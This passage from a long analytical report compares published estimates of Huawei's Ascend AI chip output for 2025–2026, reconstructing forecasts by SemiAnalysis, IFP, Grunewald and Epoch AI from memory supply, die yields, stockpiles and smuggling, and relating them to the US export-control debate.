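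ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, made a looser version of the mistake when he told McGuire that Dylan Patel wouldn't disagree with an estimate of 600,000 to 700,000. Patel's article gives a higher number for 2025 and one less than half as large for 2026. SemiAnalysis's forecast is easy to misquote because it has production falling by almost two-thirds in a year, and anyone who expects Chinese production to grow will tend to assume the lower number is for the earlier year.

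### The Institute for Progress's range for 2026

In an October 2025 report, Adamson and colleagues estimated what would happen if the US sold China the B30A, a planned Nvidia chip with half the power of the company's flagship B300. They put Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, a measure of computing power. The actual number of chips would be much larger.

They did not model Huawei's factories. They took other people's forecasts and converted them using total processing performance (TPP), the measure of calculating speed in US export rules. Their figures imply that a 910C is worth about 0.2 of a B300 and a single 910B die about 0.1. The conversions can be checked against the original forecasts, with the department's entry inferred from the low end of IFP's range for 2025:

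| Origin | Original figure | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 2025 | At most 200,000 chips | 40,000 |
| Bloomberg's sources, 2025 | Up to 1 million dies | 95,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, 2025 | 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs | 146,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, 2026 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | 62,000 |
| Bloomberg's sources, 2026 | 1.6 million dies | 160,000 |

For 2025, IFP used five estimates, adding Bernstein's and one from the *Financial Times* to the three in the table. The low end of its range, 40,000, is Kessler's maximum of 200,000 chips, converted as if all of them were 910Cs.

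The range for 2026 has only two sources. The lower end is SemiAnalysis's forecast of what Huawei could make with Chinese memory. The upper end comes from Huawei's own plan, as Bloomberg's sources described it, which included dies from inventory. If packaging losses must be subtracted from the plan's 1.6 million dies, the upper end falls to 120,000. The range isn't anyone's estimate of the uncertainty, and the method gives no reason to consider the middle more likely than the ends.

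Adamson and colleagues at IFP nevertheless averaged the two figures to get 111,000. They then added 50% for other Chinese designers, because Bernstein estimated those companies' volume at half of Huawei's, which brought the total for China to 167,000. They expected American companies to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents and US customers to buy three-quarters of them. Dividing those US purchases by China's total gives the report's headline finding that, without chip exports or smuggling, the US would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. The ratio would be 56 using SemiAnalysis's figure alone and 22 using Huawei's plan alone. The US lead is very large in either case, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as 31.

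Their comparison of manufacturing capacity is more sensitive to its inputs. They estimated that the US and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced logic wafers. They raised this to 170 to 180 times by assuming a yield of 12.5 percent for Ascend dies and 60 percent for Nvidia's. The 12.5 percent is the average of two reported yields, 5 percent and 20 percent. With the *Financial Times*'s Ascend yield of 40 percent, the advantage would be 53 to 57 times. The range for 2026 is unaffected because it doesn't use their yield figure.

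Adamson and colleagues explained their sources in the text and notes, and warned that most projections of Chinese output come from models of capacity rather than direct evidence of chips made in China. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, left out those details when he cited the range in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June (Feith 2026). He presented it as an IFP estimate and did not mention SemiAnalysis or Bloomberg. He concluded that Huawei was likely to produce 1 to 2 percent as much computing power as the United States that year.

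By then the range was eight months old and Huawei had moved on to the Ascend 950PR, but the result may still be about right. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950 at roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, so the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei reportedly aimed to make in 2026 would amount to about 99,000 B300-equivalents, which is within the range. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026. This looks higher than Feith's figure, but it compares Huawei with Nvidia alone, which is a smaller total than Feith used. Measured against IFP's forecast for Nvidia alone, the range of 62,000 to 160,000 is 1.4 to 3.7 percent.

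### How each side used the numbers

Supporters of chip sales want American companies to keep a place in the Chinese market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that licensed sales preserve US influence and that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). A high estimate of Huawei's output strengthens this case. If Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026, Chinese companies would have a reasonable substitute for Nvidia's H200, and the US would lose revenue by refusing to sell the H200 without holding China back very much.

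Opponents of the sales draw on the low estimates. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s, sold in 2026, would probably give China more computing power than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. He used his high case for Huawei, so a lower figure would make the H200s matter more. Adamson and colleagues thought B30A sales could reduce the US advantage from 31 times to less than 4 times.

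They also disputed that American sales would take business from Huawei. A company that can't meet demand will sell every chip it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market, and the Chinese government can reserve some customers for it by restricting imports. Huawei's shortage and its 60 percent price rise for the 950DT in September 2026 support the first point. But Huang's argument is about a longer period. Competition from Nvidia could lower Huawei's prices and leave it with less to invest in future chips, even if it sold as many this year, and a production estimate for 2026 can't show whether that would happen.

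Analysts with high estimates of Huawei's output do not always support sales. Patel and colleagues had the highest forecast for 2025 and still called for tighter controls, especially on HBM. They pointed out that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax its HBM restrictions, but not for access to TSMC or for lithography tools. They argued that the memory should be withheld because Huawei could make millions of chips with it. Kessler had the lowest figure and used it to warn against complacency.

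McGuire told ChinaTalk that US policy had given companies a motive to exaggerate China's chip capabilities. If the government allows sales only of chips slightly better than China's best, Nvidia gains when officials think highly of Huawei. People who designed or defended the controls have a motive to understate Chinese output, because they can cite low output as proof of success, and McGuire himself had worked on this policy in government. Neither motive shows that a particular number is wrong, but both are reasons to prefer estimates with published inputs.

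Output figures bear only indirectly on whether US controls slow China down or push it to build its own industry. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that controls had "both helped and hindered" Chinese chip companies. Beijing's drive for self-reliance intensified after the US cut off the telecommunications company ZTE in 2018. But the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people working to replace American suppliers in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it. China also came to dominate solar cells without any American controls on the equipment used to make them. Allen concluded that chipmaking tools had held China back mainly because they are so hard to build.

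A year later Congress was paying more attention to the American chips China already had. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 senators from both parties questioned Huang about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. At the time, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was arguing that the US should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

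## Erich Grunewald's simulation, early 2026

Most of the estimates above leave out at least one input that a reader would need to check them. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, stated his inputs more fully than any earlier forecaster in a simulation he published on The Substrate, the AI hardware blog he edits. He used it to estimate how much AI computing power China would acquire in 2026 from all sources, including imports and smuggling. For Ascends made in China, his median was about 40,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 25,000 to 200,000.

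A Monte Carlo simulation replaces each uncertain input with a range of values, some more likely than others. A computer draws a random value for each input, works out the total, and repeats this thousands of times to show how often each total comes up.

The method suits this problem because an analyst doesn't have to choose between two conflicting reports, and readers can see how uncertain the estimate is. But the interval reflects only the uncertainties the analyst included, so if the model omits a source of memory, running more simulations won't correct the error.

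### A surplus of dies

Grunewald took SMIC's capacity, 60,000 advanced wafers a month, from SemiAnalysis. He gave Huawei 75 percent of those wafers and assumed that half of Huawei's share would go to AI chips and half to phone processors and other products. He used a die of 666 mm², the size of the 910B's. For yield he took the mean of three reported figures (35, 40 and 65 percent), which is 46.7 percent. The point values can be multiplied by hand:

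| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's advanced wafers in a year | 60,000 × 12 | 720,000 |
| Wafers for Huawei | 720,000 × 75% | 540,000 |
| Wafers for AI chips | 540,000 × 50% | 270,000 |
| Dies on those wafers | 270,000 × 80 | 21.6 million |
| Good dies | 21.6 million × 46.7% | 10.1 million |

Grunewald's simulation gave a median of about 9.4 million, 7 percent lower. A small gap in this direction is normal when a model multiplies several uncertain numbers, because a few runs in which all of them are high raise the average but hardly move the median.

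Several of these inputs look generous. The 65 percent yield has the weakest support of the three and raises the mean the most. With Allen's 20 percent, the same wafers hold 4.3 million good dies. The 60,000 wafers are the level SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to reach in 2026, not an average for the year. With the 483,000 wafers calculated earlier for 2026 deliveries, the number of good dies falls to 6.8 million. The split between AI and phone chips is an assumption, and Patel and colleagues thought Ascend got a relatively low share of SMIC's wafers.

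This part of the model has the most inputs but little effect on the result, because memory runs out first, as it did in SemiAnalysis's forecast. Even 7 million HBM stacks, the higher of Grunewald's two memory forecasts, would be enough for only 1.75 million dies.

The 9.4 million figure is best read as what SMIC could supply if Huawei wanted that many. Huawei's plan for the year, according to Bloomberg, was for about a sixth as many. Either Huawei expected much less from SMIC than Grunewald did, or it saw no point in paying for dies it couldn't pair with memory.

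### Two million stacks or seven million

For memory, Grunewald gave equal weight to SemiAnalysis's forecast of 2 million stacks and his own extrapolation of Chinese production, about 7 million stacks. His extrapolation had an 80 percent interval from 2.5 million to 18.6 million.

Grunewald assumed eight stacks per chip, as in the 910C, and a packaging yield of 70 percent. Two million stacks then make 175,000 finished chips. Patel and colleagues got more from the same memory, 250,000 to 300,000, because they did not subtract packaging losses. The roughly 7 million stacks in Grunewald's own forecast make about 590,000 chips. Exactly 7 million would make 612,500, so he probably rounded up from around 6.7 million.

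The 7 million also appears in *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), which Grunewald wrote with Raghav Akula. They call it their best guess for CXMT and other Chinese makers together, and describe it as highly uncertain. They write "dies" but must mean stacks, since they divide by eight stacks per chip to reach about 600,000 chips. They do not show how they arrived at the 7 million.

Grunewald may have reached his figure by extrapolating from CXMT's expected capacity. A full year at the rate that SemiAnalysis forecast in June 2026 for that December would produce 6.4 million stacks. Grunewald can't have used this forecast, which came out after his own, but similar capacity figures would give a similar result.

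If he reached his figure that way, the two memory forecasts may rest on nearly the same assumptions about CXMT's factories. As calculated earlier, the same expansion gives 3.7 million stacks from wafers started during the year, but only about 2 million in time for chips finished by December. Timing could then explain nearly all of the gap between 2 and 7 million, and only the lower figure would be relevant to how many chips Huawei could finish in 2026. The other Chinese memory makers, which SemiAnalysis's figure leaves out, would explain a little more of the gap.

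The type of memory is another reason to doubt the higher figure. Grunewald and Akula expected most of the 7 million stacks to be HBM3, although CXMT was then making an older generation. Mujtaba reports in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT had trouble developing HBM3 and postponed it to the second half of 2026. Stacks that CXMT starts making in the autumn will mostly go into chips finished in 2027.

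### What equal weighting does

The table below converts the memory forecasts into chips and computing power. It counts a 910C as 0.2 of a B300, the rate that Adamson and colleagues at IFP used.

| HBM stacks | Where the figure comes from | Finished 910Cs | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | SemiAnalysis | 175,000 | 35,000 |
| 2.5 million | Bottom of Grunewald's 80% interval | 219,000 | 44,000 |
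| 4.5 million | Average of the two forecasts | 394,000 | 79,000 |
| 7 million | Grunewald's central figure | 613,000 | 123,000 |
| 18.6 million | Top of Grunewald's 80% interval | 1.63 million | 326,000 |

Grunewald's median of 40,000 is very close to the figure in the SemiAnalysis row and only about a third of his own central figure, even though the model weights both forecasts equally. This results from the way the two forecasts combine. If half the runs use SemiAnalysis's number, give or take a little, and half draw from Grunewald's much wider range, the results form a tall, narrow peak around 35,000 and a long, low hump to its right. Nearly half of all runs fall in or near the peak, and a few of the others fall below it, so the median is in the peak or just above it.

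A rough reconstruction along these lines gives a median between 35,000 and 47,000, depending on how much doubt one allows around SemiAnalysis's figure. (It assumes that Grunewald's range is a lognormal curve, which is symmetrical in ratios. His interval fits one well, since its ends are 2.8 times below and 2.7 times above 7 million.)

A median in this position can change a lot even when the evidence about CXMT stays the same. If Grunewald had given his own forecast 70 percent of the weight instead of 50, the reconstructed median would rise to about 77,000, roughly twice the published one. If he had averaged the two forecasts first and put a range around the result, he would have got about 79,000. The headline number therefore depends heavily on a choice of weights that nobody has much basis for.

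The two halves are also in some tension. SemiAnalysis's figure of 2 million stacks lies below Grunewald's 80 percent interval, and the lognormal curve gives only about a 6 percent chance of so few. He gave half the weight to a number that is improbable under his own extrapolation. This is defensible if he thought the extrapolation might be wrong altogether. Later evidence on timing and HBM3 suggests that he should have given SemiAnalysis's figure more weight.

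The top of his interval is harder to reproduce. The highest 5 percent of all runs should be roughly the highest 10 percent of the runs that use his own memory forecast, so the interval should end near 326,000 B300-equivalents instead of 200,000. Runs with unusually few dies would lower that endpoint somewhat, but there can't be many of them, because the median is 9.4 million dies.

### Inputs that move together

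A simulation that draws each input separately treats the inputs as independent, but these inputs are related. SMIC prefers to make small phone processors while its yield on large dies is poor, so a low yield tends to come with a low share of wafers for AI chips. Memory affects that share too, since Huawei has less reason to order Ascend dies when it is short of HBM. Separate draws therefore produce too few runs in which everything goes badly or everything goes well. This makes the range for dies too narrow, though most of that error does not reach the final result because there is a surplus of dies.

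CXMT and SMIC both depend on imported equipment, and this link does affect the final result. Grunewald and Akula name Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron among CXMT's suppliers. If the US and its allies further restricted sales or servicing, logic and memory could both fall short. The two memory forecasts are also linked, because both mainly concern CXMT. Averaging them as if they were independent measurements would make the result look more certain than it is. Grunewald's equal weighting at least avoids that error, because it keeps the whole gap between the two forecasts inside the interval.

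A second simulation, of smuggling, gives a clearer idea of how far such an interval can be trusted. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* drew its inputs 200,000 times to estimate how many American chips smugglers brought into China in 2025. The median was 240,000 H100-equivalents. Then news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. The author raised the lower bound on smuggling in response, and the median rose 30 percent to 312,000, a change that more draws could not have predicted.

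### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is the Ascend 950PR. Huawei's reported target for that chip alone, about 99,000 B300-equivalents, is two and a half times Grunewald's median for all Chinese-made Ascends. His model cannot account for the chip if, as Epoch AI infers, it does not use HBM. The mistake was easy to make in early 2026 because, according to Tom's Hardware, Huawei had presented its new memory as its own HBM, developed with CXMT. Anyone who believed this would have expected the HBM shortage to limit 950PR production as well.

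The model also assumes eight stacks per chip, twice what the 950DT needs. Putting 2 million stacks into 950DTs would double the number of chips, but a 950DT is weaker than a 910C, so total computing power would rise only from 35,000 to about 46,000 B300-equivalents.

The simulation also includes no foreign HBM, although Grunewald and Akula thought it likely that smugglers would divert some to China or were already doing so. Every million smuggled stacks would be enough for 87,500 finished 910Cs, or 17,500 B300-equivalents. Any of the 2024 stockpile that lasted into 2026 would add to this. Bloomberg's figures for 2025 imply that 3.7 million stacks remained, which would be worth 65,000 B300-equivalents, but IDC's shipment count implies that almost none did.

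Grunewald separately counts Ascends that foreign factories make illegally for Huawei. These chips also need HBM, so dies that Huawei gets from TSMC through a proxy only add to its die surplus, unless the chips are packaged abroad or Huawei also gets HBM with the dies.

Grunewald's simulation also omits other Chinese designers. By ChinaTalk's count, T-Head, Kunlunxin, Cambricon, Hygon and five smaller companies had sold chips equivalent to about 204,000 H100s, or 23 percent of all the computing power that Chinese designers had supplied. Adding a similar share to Grunewald's total would count some chips twice, because he converts all of China's HBM into 910Cs and so already counts any stack that Cambricon obtains as Huawei's. For those chips, the omission overstates Huawei's output but leaves the national total about right. Only designers that use other kinds of memory, or foreign HBM, would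 raise the national total.

Nearly all of these omissions lower the estimate. The 40,000 figure is reasonable for the computing power that Chinese HBM could support in 2026, but too low for everything Huawei would make.

### Whether the result is a quarter of the total

Grunewald expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 150,000 to 600,000. He compared this total with a single data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas, which will house over 300,000. Legally imported Nvidia H200s would make up about 60 percent of China's total, Ascends made in China about 25 percent, and smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad the rest.

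A quarter of 320,000 is 80,000, which is twice his median for Ascends. Using that median, their share would be 12.5 percent. He may have calculated the shares from averages and the headline from the median. Averages for several sources add up to the average of the total, while medians generally do not, and a long tail of high results raises an average well above the median. The simple average of the two memory forecasts is 79,000, almost exactly a quarter. This is a guess at his method, but it would mean that both of his numbers are right and describe different things, so multiplying one by the other would give a misleading result.

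One reader reasonably replied that Grunewald should have stated the number of H200s and Huawei chips, or given a conversion table, so that people could compare his forecast with others. At the rates used above, his median for Ascends comes to 200,000 910Cs, and the 25 percent share to 400,000. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, or about 0.26 times as fast as a B300, so his 60 percent comes to roughly 730,000 H200s. The US reportedly capped licences at 75,000 chips per customer (King 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*), so about ten Chinese companies would have to buy their full allowance to reach that total.

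The H200 part of the forecast has held up worst. In August 2026, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still called successful H200 shipments into China highly uncertain and expected domestic chips to take nearly 90 percent of the country's high-end market. If no H200s arrived, the rest of Grunewald's forecast would come to 128,000 B300-equivalents. The same 80,000 from Ascends would then be 62 percent of China's supply, more than double Huawei's share in the full forecast, with no change in Huawei's output.

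King, writing on The Substrate in May, thought researchers had "a reasonably good idea" of how much computing power China would produce and acquire in 2026. Grunewald's intervals are too wide to justify that much confidence. She was writing about the computing power that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds, for which her own bounds, 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, differ by a factor of 13. Grunewald's intervals are narrower, with the top four times the bottom for all acquisitions and eight times for Chinese-made Ascends alone.

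## Epoch AI, 2026: counting by source of memory

Grunewald's simulation covered only Ascends with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI also counted chips without HBM and chips with foreign HBM, and arrived at a much larger number. Its median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million depend on Chinese HBM.

Epoch AI starts its calculation from memory because it thinks Huawei will run out of HBM before it runs out of logic dies. An estimate that starts from wafers, as Grunewald's did for the dies, can include surplus dies that Huawei can't use. Starting from memory also helps show which chips Huawei can make, since each type of memory fits only some of them.

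| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Not HBM; probably similar to LPDDR | 750,000 | Huawei's reported production target |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | Stockpile minus past use; distributors' revenues |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | Forecast of CXMT's wafers |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | Distributors' revenues |

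Epoch AI calls this mix uncertain but notes that its total is close to the 1.5 million Ascends that Huawei expects to ship in 2026, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because half of Epoch's total also comes from a reported Huawei target. If both reports come from the same internal plan, that half would match automatically.

### The 950PR, without HBM

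Huawei makes the Ascend 950 in two versions that use the same logic dies but different memory. The 950PR has 128 GB with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT has up to 144 GB with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second.

Huawei calls both kinds of memory HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* reports that the company described the 950PR's memory as in-house HBM that would compete with SK Hynix's and Samsung's. Huawei has not disclosed where or how this memory is made, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

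Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, the slower and cheaper memory used in phones, than to HBM. A purported photograph of the chip shows large memory modules that sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950PR also has the same memory capacity as the 910C but half the bandwidth. In early 2026, CXMT was making too little HBM to supply hundreds of thousands of chips, but it was making plenty of LPDDR. Epoch also thinks CXMT may have designed a custom memory for Huawei that falls between the two types.

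The chip's purpose fits this explanation. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which an AI model processes a user's prompt. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data, so slow memory limits it less. Decode, the stage in which the model generates its answer, needs faster memory because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly. Huawei can therefore save its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles decode better.

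The quantities also support Epoch AI's position. If 80 percent of packages survive, 750,000 950PRs need about 120 million GB of memory. That would be 5 million HBM stacks of 24 GB each, more than twice what SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make all year. Either the 950PR doesn't use Chinese HBM or Huawei can't make anywhere near 750,000. The same amount of LPDDR would supply only 10 million phones with 12 GB each.

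Prices are less clear evidence of whether the 950PR contains HBM. Its price rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 in September. Reuters linked the price rises for Chinese AI chips to the cost of HBM, which would suggest that the 950PR contains some. But ordinary memory was also scarce, which could also have raised the price, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* attributes an earlier rise of about 20 percent to demand from companies running DeepSeek's V4 model.

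The 750,000 figure comes from the same Tom's Hardware article, which gives it as Huawei's production target without identifying who reported it. For this half of the total, Epoch AI used that target unchanged and judged that CXMT could probably supply the memory, rather than calculating output from memory supply.

### What was left of the stockpile

The remaining stockpile could supply memory for 280,000 of the 430,000 910Cs, and smuggling made the other 150,000 possible. Epoch AI gives enough detail to reproduce the 280,000 exactly. Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million foreign stacks that SemiAnalysis counted, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips contain 6.08 million stacks, or 7.6 million including the 20 percent lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would make 350,000 910Cs,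 or 280,000 after the same packaging losses.

This is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers, so modest changes to the inputs have a big effect on it:

| Change to Epoch AI's inputs | Stacks left for 2026 | Finished 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 million | 280,000 |
| Packaging yield of 75%, as Allen reported | 2.3 million | 215,000 |
| Huawei received 70% of the stacks | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
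| Huawei received all the stacks | 5.4 million | 540,000 |
| All Ascends shipped in 2024 used the stockpile | 0.8 million | 80,000 |

The last row covers chips Huawei made earlier in 2024. If 610,000 of Epoch's 800,000 Ascends for 2025 were 910Cs, the other 190,000 were presumably 910Bs, which leaves only about 110,000 910Bs for late 2024. SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascends for all of 2024. Leaving out the earlier chips is reasonable if they used memory Huawei already had, but nobody has published how much memory that was.

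Huawei probably can't use this memory in its newer HBM chip, the 950DT. The stockpile is largely 16 GB stacks of the older HBM2E, and each of the 950DT's four positions needs a faster stack of at least 24 GB. It therefore makes sense for Huawei to keep making the older 910C as well. Reuters reported that the 910C was still selling in September 2026, for more than 110,000 yuan.

### Smuggling inferred from revenue

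Nobody publishes figures for smuggled memory, so Epoch AI estimated the amount from the monthly revenues of CoAsia and Faraday, the two companies in the scheme that SemiAnalysis had alleged. It set a baseline for each company's revenue, treated everything above that as sales of smuggled HBM, and divided the excess by an assumed price of $15 per GB. It then assumed that Huawei got 80 percent of the memory.

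The estimated memory for 2025 was enough for about 150,000 910Cs. Huawei would have used it that year, saving enough stockpiled memory for the same number of chips in 2026. The estimated memory for 2026 was enough for 80,000 950DTs. Working backwards from these figures with a packaging yield of 80 percent gives about $450 million of extra revenue in 2025 and $180 million in 2026.

Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly uncertain and speculative" and advises readers to treat it as a scenario. One reason is the price of $15 per GB. Epoch describes this price as very conservative elsewhere in the study, where it calculates the cost of smuggling an enormous amount of HBM. Here, though, Epoch uses the price to convert revenue into memory, so a lower price makes the estimate larger. Reuters reports that HBM on China's grey market typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay. At $45 per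 GB, the same revenue would account for only 50,000 910Cs and 27,000 950DTs. The correct price may still be close to $15 if other middlemen further along the chain took most of the markup.

Adding CoAsia's and Faraday's revenue increases together could also count the same memory twice. In SemiAnalysis's account, CoAsia sold the HBM to Faraday, which had it packaged and sold it on, so one shipment would raise both companies' revenues. Either company could also have had a good month for an unrelated reason.

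The type of memory matters too. SemiAnalysis alleged that the smuggled memory was HBM2E, whereas Epoch AI assumed it was HBM3 or HBM3E. If SemiAnalysis is right and the trade still involved HBM2E in 2026, Huawei could not have used that memory in 950DTs, but could have made about 60,000 more 910Cs instead.

This method misses any smuggler whose accounts are not public. SemiAnalysis thought the CoAsia trade had stopped by September 2025, and Epoch's figures for smuggled memory fall by more than half between 2025 and 2026. But Reuters's sources said Chinese chipmakers had increasingly relied on the grey market since the 2024 controls. If the trade moved to other companies, the estimate of 80,000 chips could be too low. Public evidence shows that smuggling continued in 2026 but is not good enough to measure how much.

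### From CXMT's wafers to 950DTs

For Chinese HBM, Epoch AI starts with SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM output from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of this output, falling to 65 percent by 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for the memory. It also gives Huawei all of XMC's output, which it sets at a tenth of CXMT's, so Huawei's supply initially equals 85 percent of CXMT's output.

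Epoch then makes two timing adjustments that together cut the result to a quarter. The 30,000 figure is the rate for December only, and because of the five-month delay, only wafers started by the end of July count towards 2026.

The table reconstructs the effect using SemiAnalysis's yields and the same 110 mm² memory die as before, which together give just under 18 working stacks per wafer. It assumes that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month in late 2025 and that this number then grew by about 16 percent a month. Each 950DT takes four stacks, and 80 percent of packages work.

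| Wafers counted for 2026 | Wafers | CXMT's stacks | Stacks for Huawei, with XMC's | 950DTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December rate × 12 | 360,000 | 6.4 million | 5.4 million | 1,090,000 |
| Started during the year | 167,000 | 3.0 million | 2.5 million | 505,000 |
| In chips finished during the year | 87,000 | 1.5 million | 1.3 million | 262,000 |

An analyst who multiplied the December rate by twelve would therefore forecast more than a million 950DTs instead of about a quarter of a million. The forecast also depends on how output grows. If CXMT raised its monthly output by the same number of wafers each month, 111,000 wafers would count, the cut would be only a little more than threefold, and Huawei could make 335,000 chips.

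The reconstruction is 9 percent above Epoch AI's figure of 240,000, and a larger memory die could explain the difference. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use 24 GB stacks of eight dies, or 3 GB per die. The dies in the stockpiled 16 GB stacks hold 2 GB each.

Four of these stacks give a 950DT 96 GB of memory. Huawei also lists a 144 GB version, which Epoch AI thinks uses stacks of twelve dies. CXMT is less likely to be able to mass-produce those stacks. If Huawei made only the 144 GB version, the same memory dies would supply at most 160,000 chips, and probably fewer, because taller stacks are harder to make.

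### CXMT's progress since August 2026

Reports since the summer suggest that 240,000 is too high. Reuters' *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026) cited a report by *The Information* at the end of August that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Two months later, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited people familiar with CXMT's plans, who said that it had sent samples to several chip designers. One of these people expected limited production to begin within two months.

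With Epoch's five-month delay, memory wafers that CXMT starts in November would reach finished chips in April 2027, so HBM3E can add little to Huawei's output in 2026. Most of the 240,000 950DTs would need HBM3 from wafers that CXMT or XMC started by July. But in June SemiAnalysis thought CXMT was still struggling to supply HBM3 reliably, and Mujtaba had reported that CXMT had postponed HBM3 to the second half of the year.

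Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. "In volume" is vague, and CXMT's output would look small beside SK Hynix's even if it had met the forecast. But the forecast had CXMT starting more than 25,000 HBM wafers a month by then, which would be hard to overlook. Downing also notes that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source. If Epoch AI is right about the 950PR, some or all of that memory was not really HBM.

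The two people who spoke to Reuters put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. In SemiAnalysis's forecast, about 25 percent of CXMT's memory dies end up in usable stacks, which is in the middle of that range. The two figures agree only if the Reuters figure includes losses from stacking. If it covers only the individual dies, and 70 percent of the good ones survive stacking, the overall yield is 14 to 21 percent and the same wafers would supply 14 to 43 percent fewer chips than in SemiAnalysis's forecast.

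Huawei has said that the 950DT will be available in the fourth quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will finish 320,000 by the end of December, though Huawei's September 2025 plan called for only 100,000. Huawei could build up stock before sales begin, but the price suggests it has little to spare. According to Reuters, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card in September, while Epoch AI had thought $20,000 was a reasonable guess.

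Other signs point to a continuing shortage. Huawei's Eric Xu said in September that capacity was too tight to meet even Chinese demand, according to SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). Huawei also reduced the planned size of its Ascend 960 supernode from 15,488 chips to 4,096, which experts attributed to limited capacity and HBM. Popa (2026) noted in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened. None of this shows how many Ascends Huawei made. Some of CXMT's new memory may never go into a 950DT, because Huawei plans to launch that chip's successor, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne.

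### Two smaller dies

Huawei also gets more Ascend 950s than 910Cs from a wafer, because each logic die in the 950 is about 400 mm², compared with 665 mm² in the 910C. According to Epoch AI, yield probably mattered more for the 950 because Huawei expected to depend much more on SMIC after using up its TSMC dies.

If 20 percent of 665 mm² dies work, the simple yield formula gives a yield at 400 mm² of

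0.20^(400/665) = 0.38

| | 910C die | Ascend 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield at the same defect density | 20% | 38% |
| Good dies per wafer | 16 | 54 |
| Chips per wafer, before packaging losses | 8 | 27 |

About half of the improvement comes from fitting more dies on the wafer and half from the higher yield. The gain is slightly smaller if defects cluster. With the clustering used earlier, the yield at 400 mm² is 33 percent and a wafer gives 47 good dies, still about three times as many as before.

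SMIC makes the 950 on its newer N+3 process, which may have a higher defect density. But the density would have to be more than twice as high to cancel the gain, because even an 11 percent yield would give 16 good dies per wafer.

An estimate for 2026 based on the old die will therefore be badly wrong. Epoch's 1.07 million 950s need about 2.7 million good dies if 80 percent of packages work. At 54 good dies per wafer, SMIC can make them from 4,100 wafers a month. An analyst using the old die's 16 per wafer would calculate 13,900, more than two-thirds of the 20,000 that Nikkei gave as the upper limit for all of China, and might wrongly dismiss the forecast. Using the old die did little harm to Grunewald's estimate because memory set his limit, but an estimate of 950PR output has to use the new one.

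### If logic dies run out first

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will have enough logic dies and packaging capacity. Epoch says its forecasts of output from Chinese HBM become upper bounds if either falls short. The assumption is consistent with the forecast by Patel and colleagues, who expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025.

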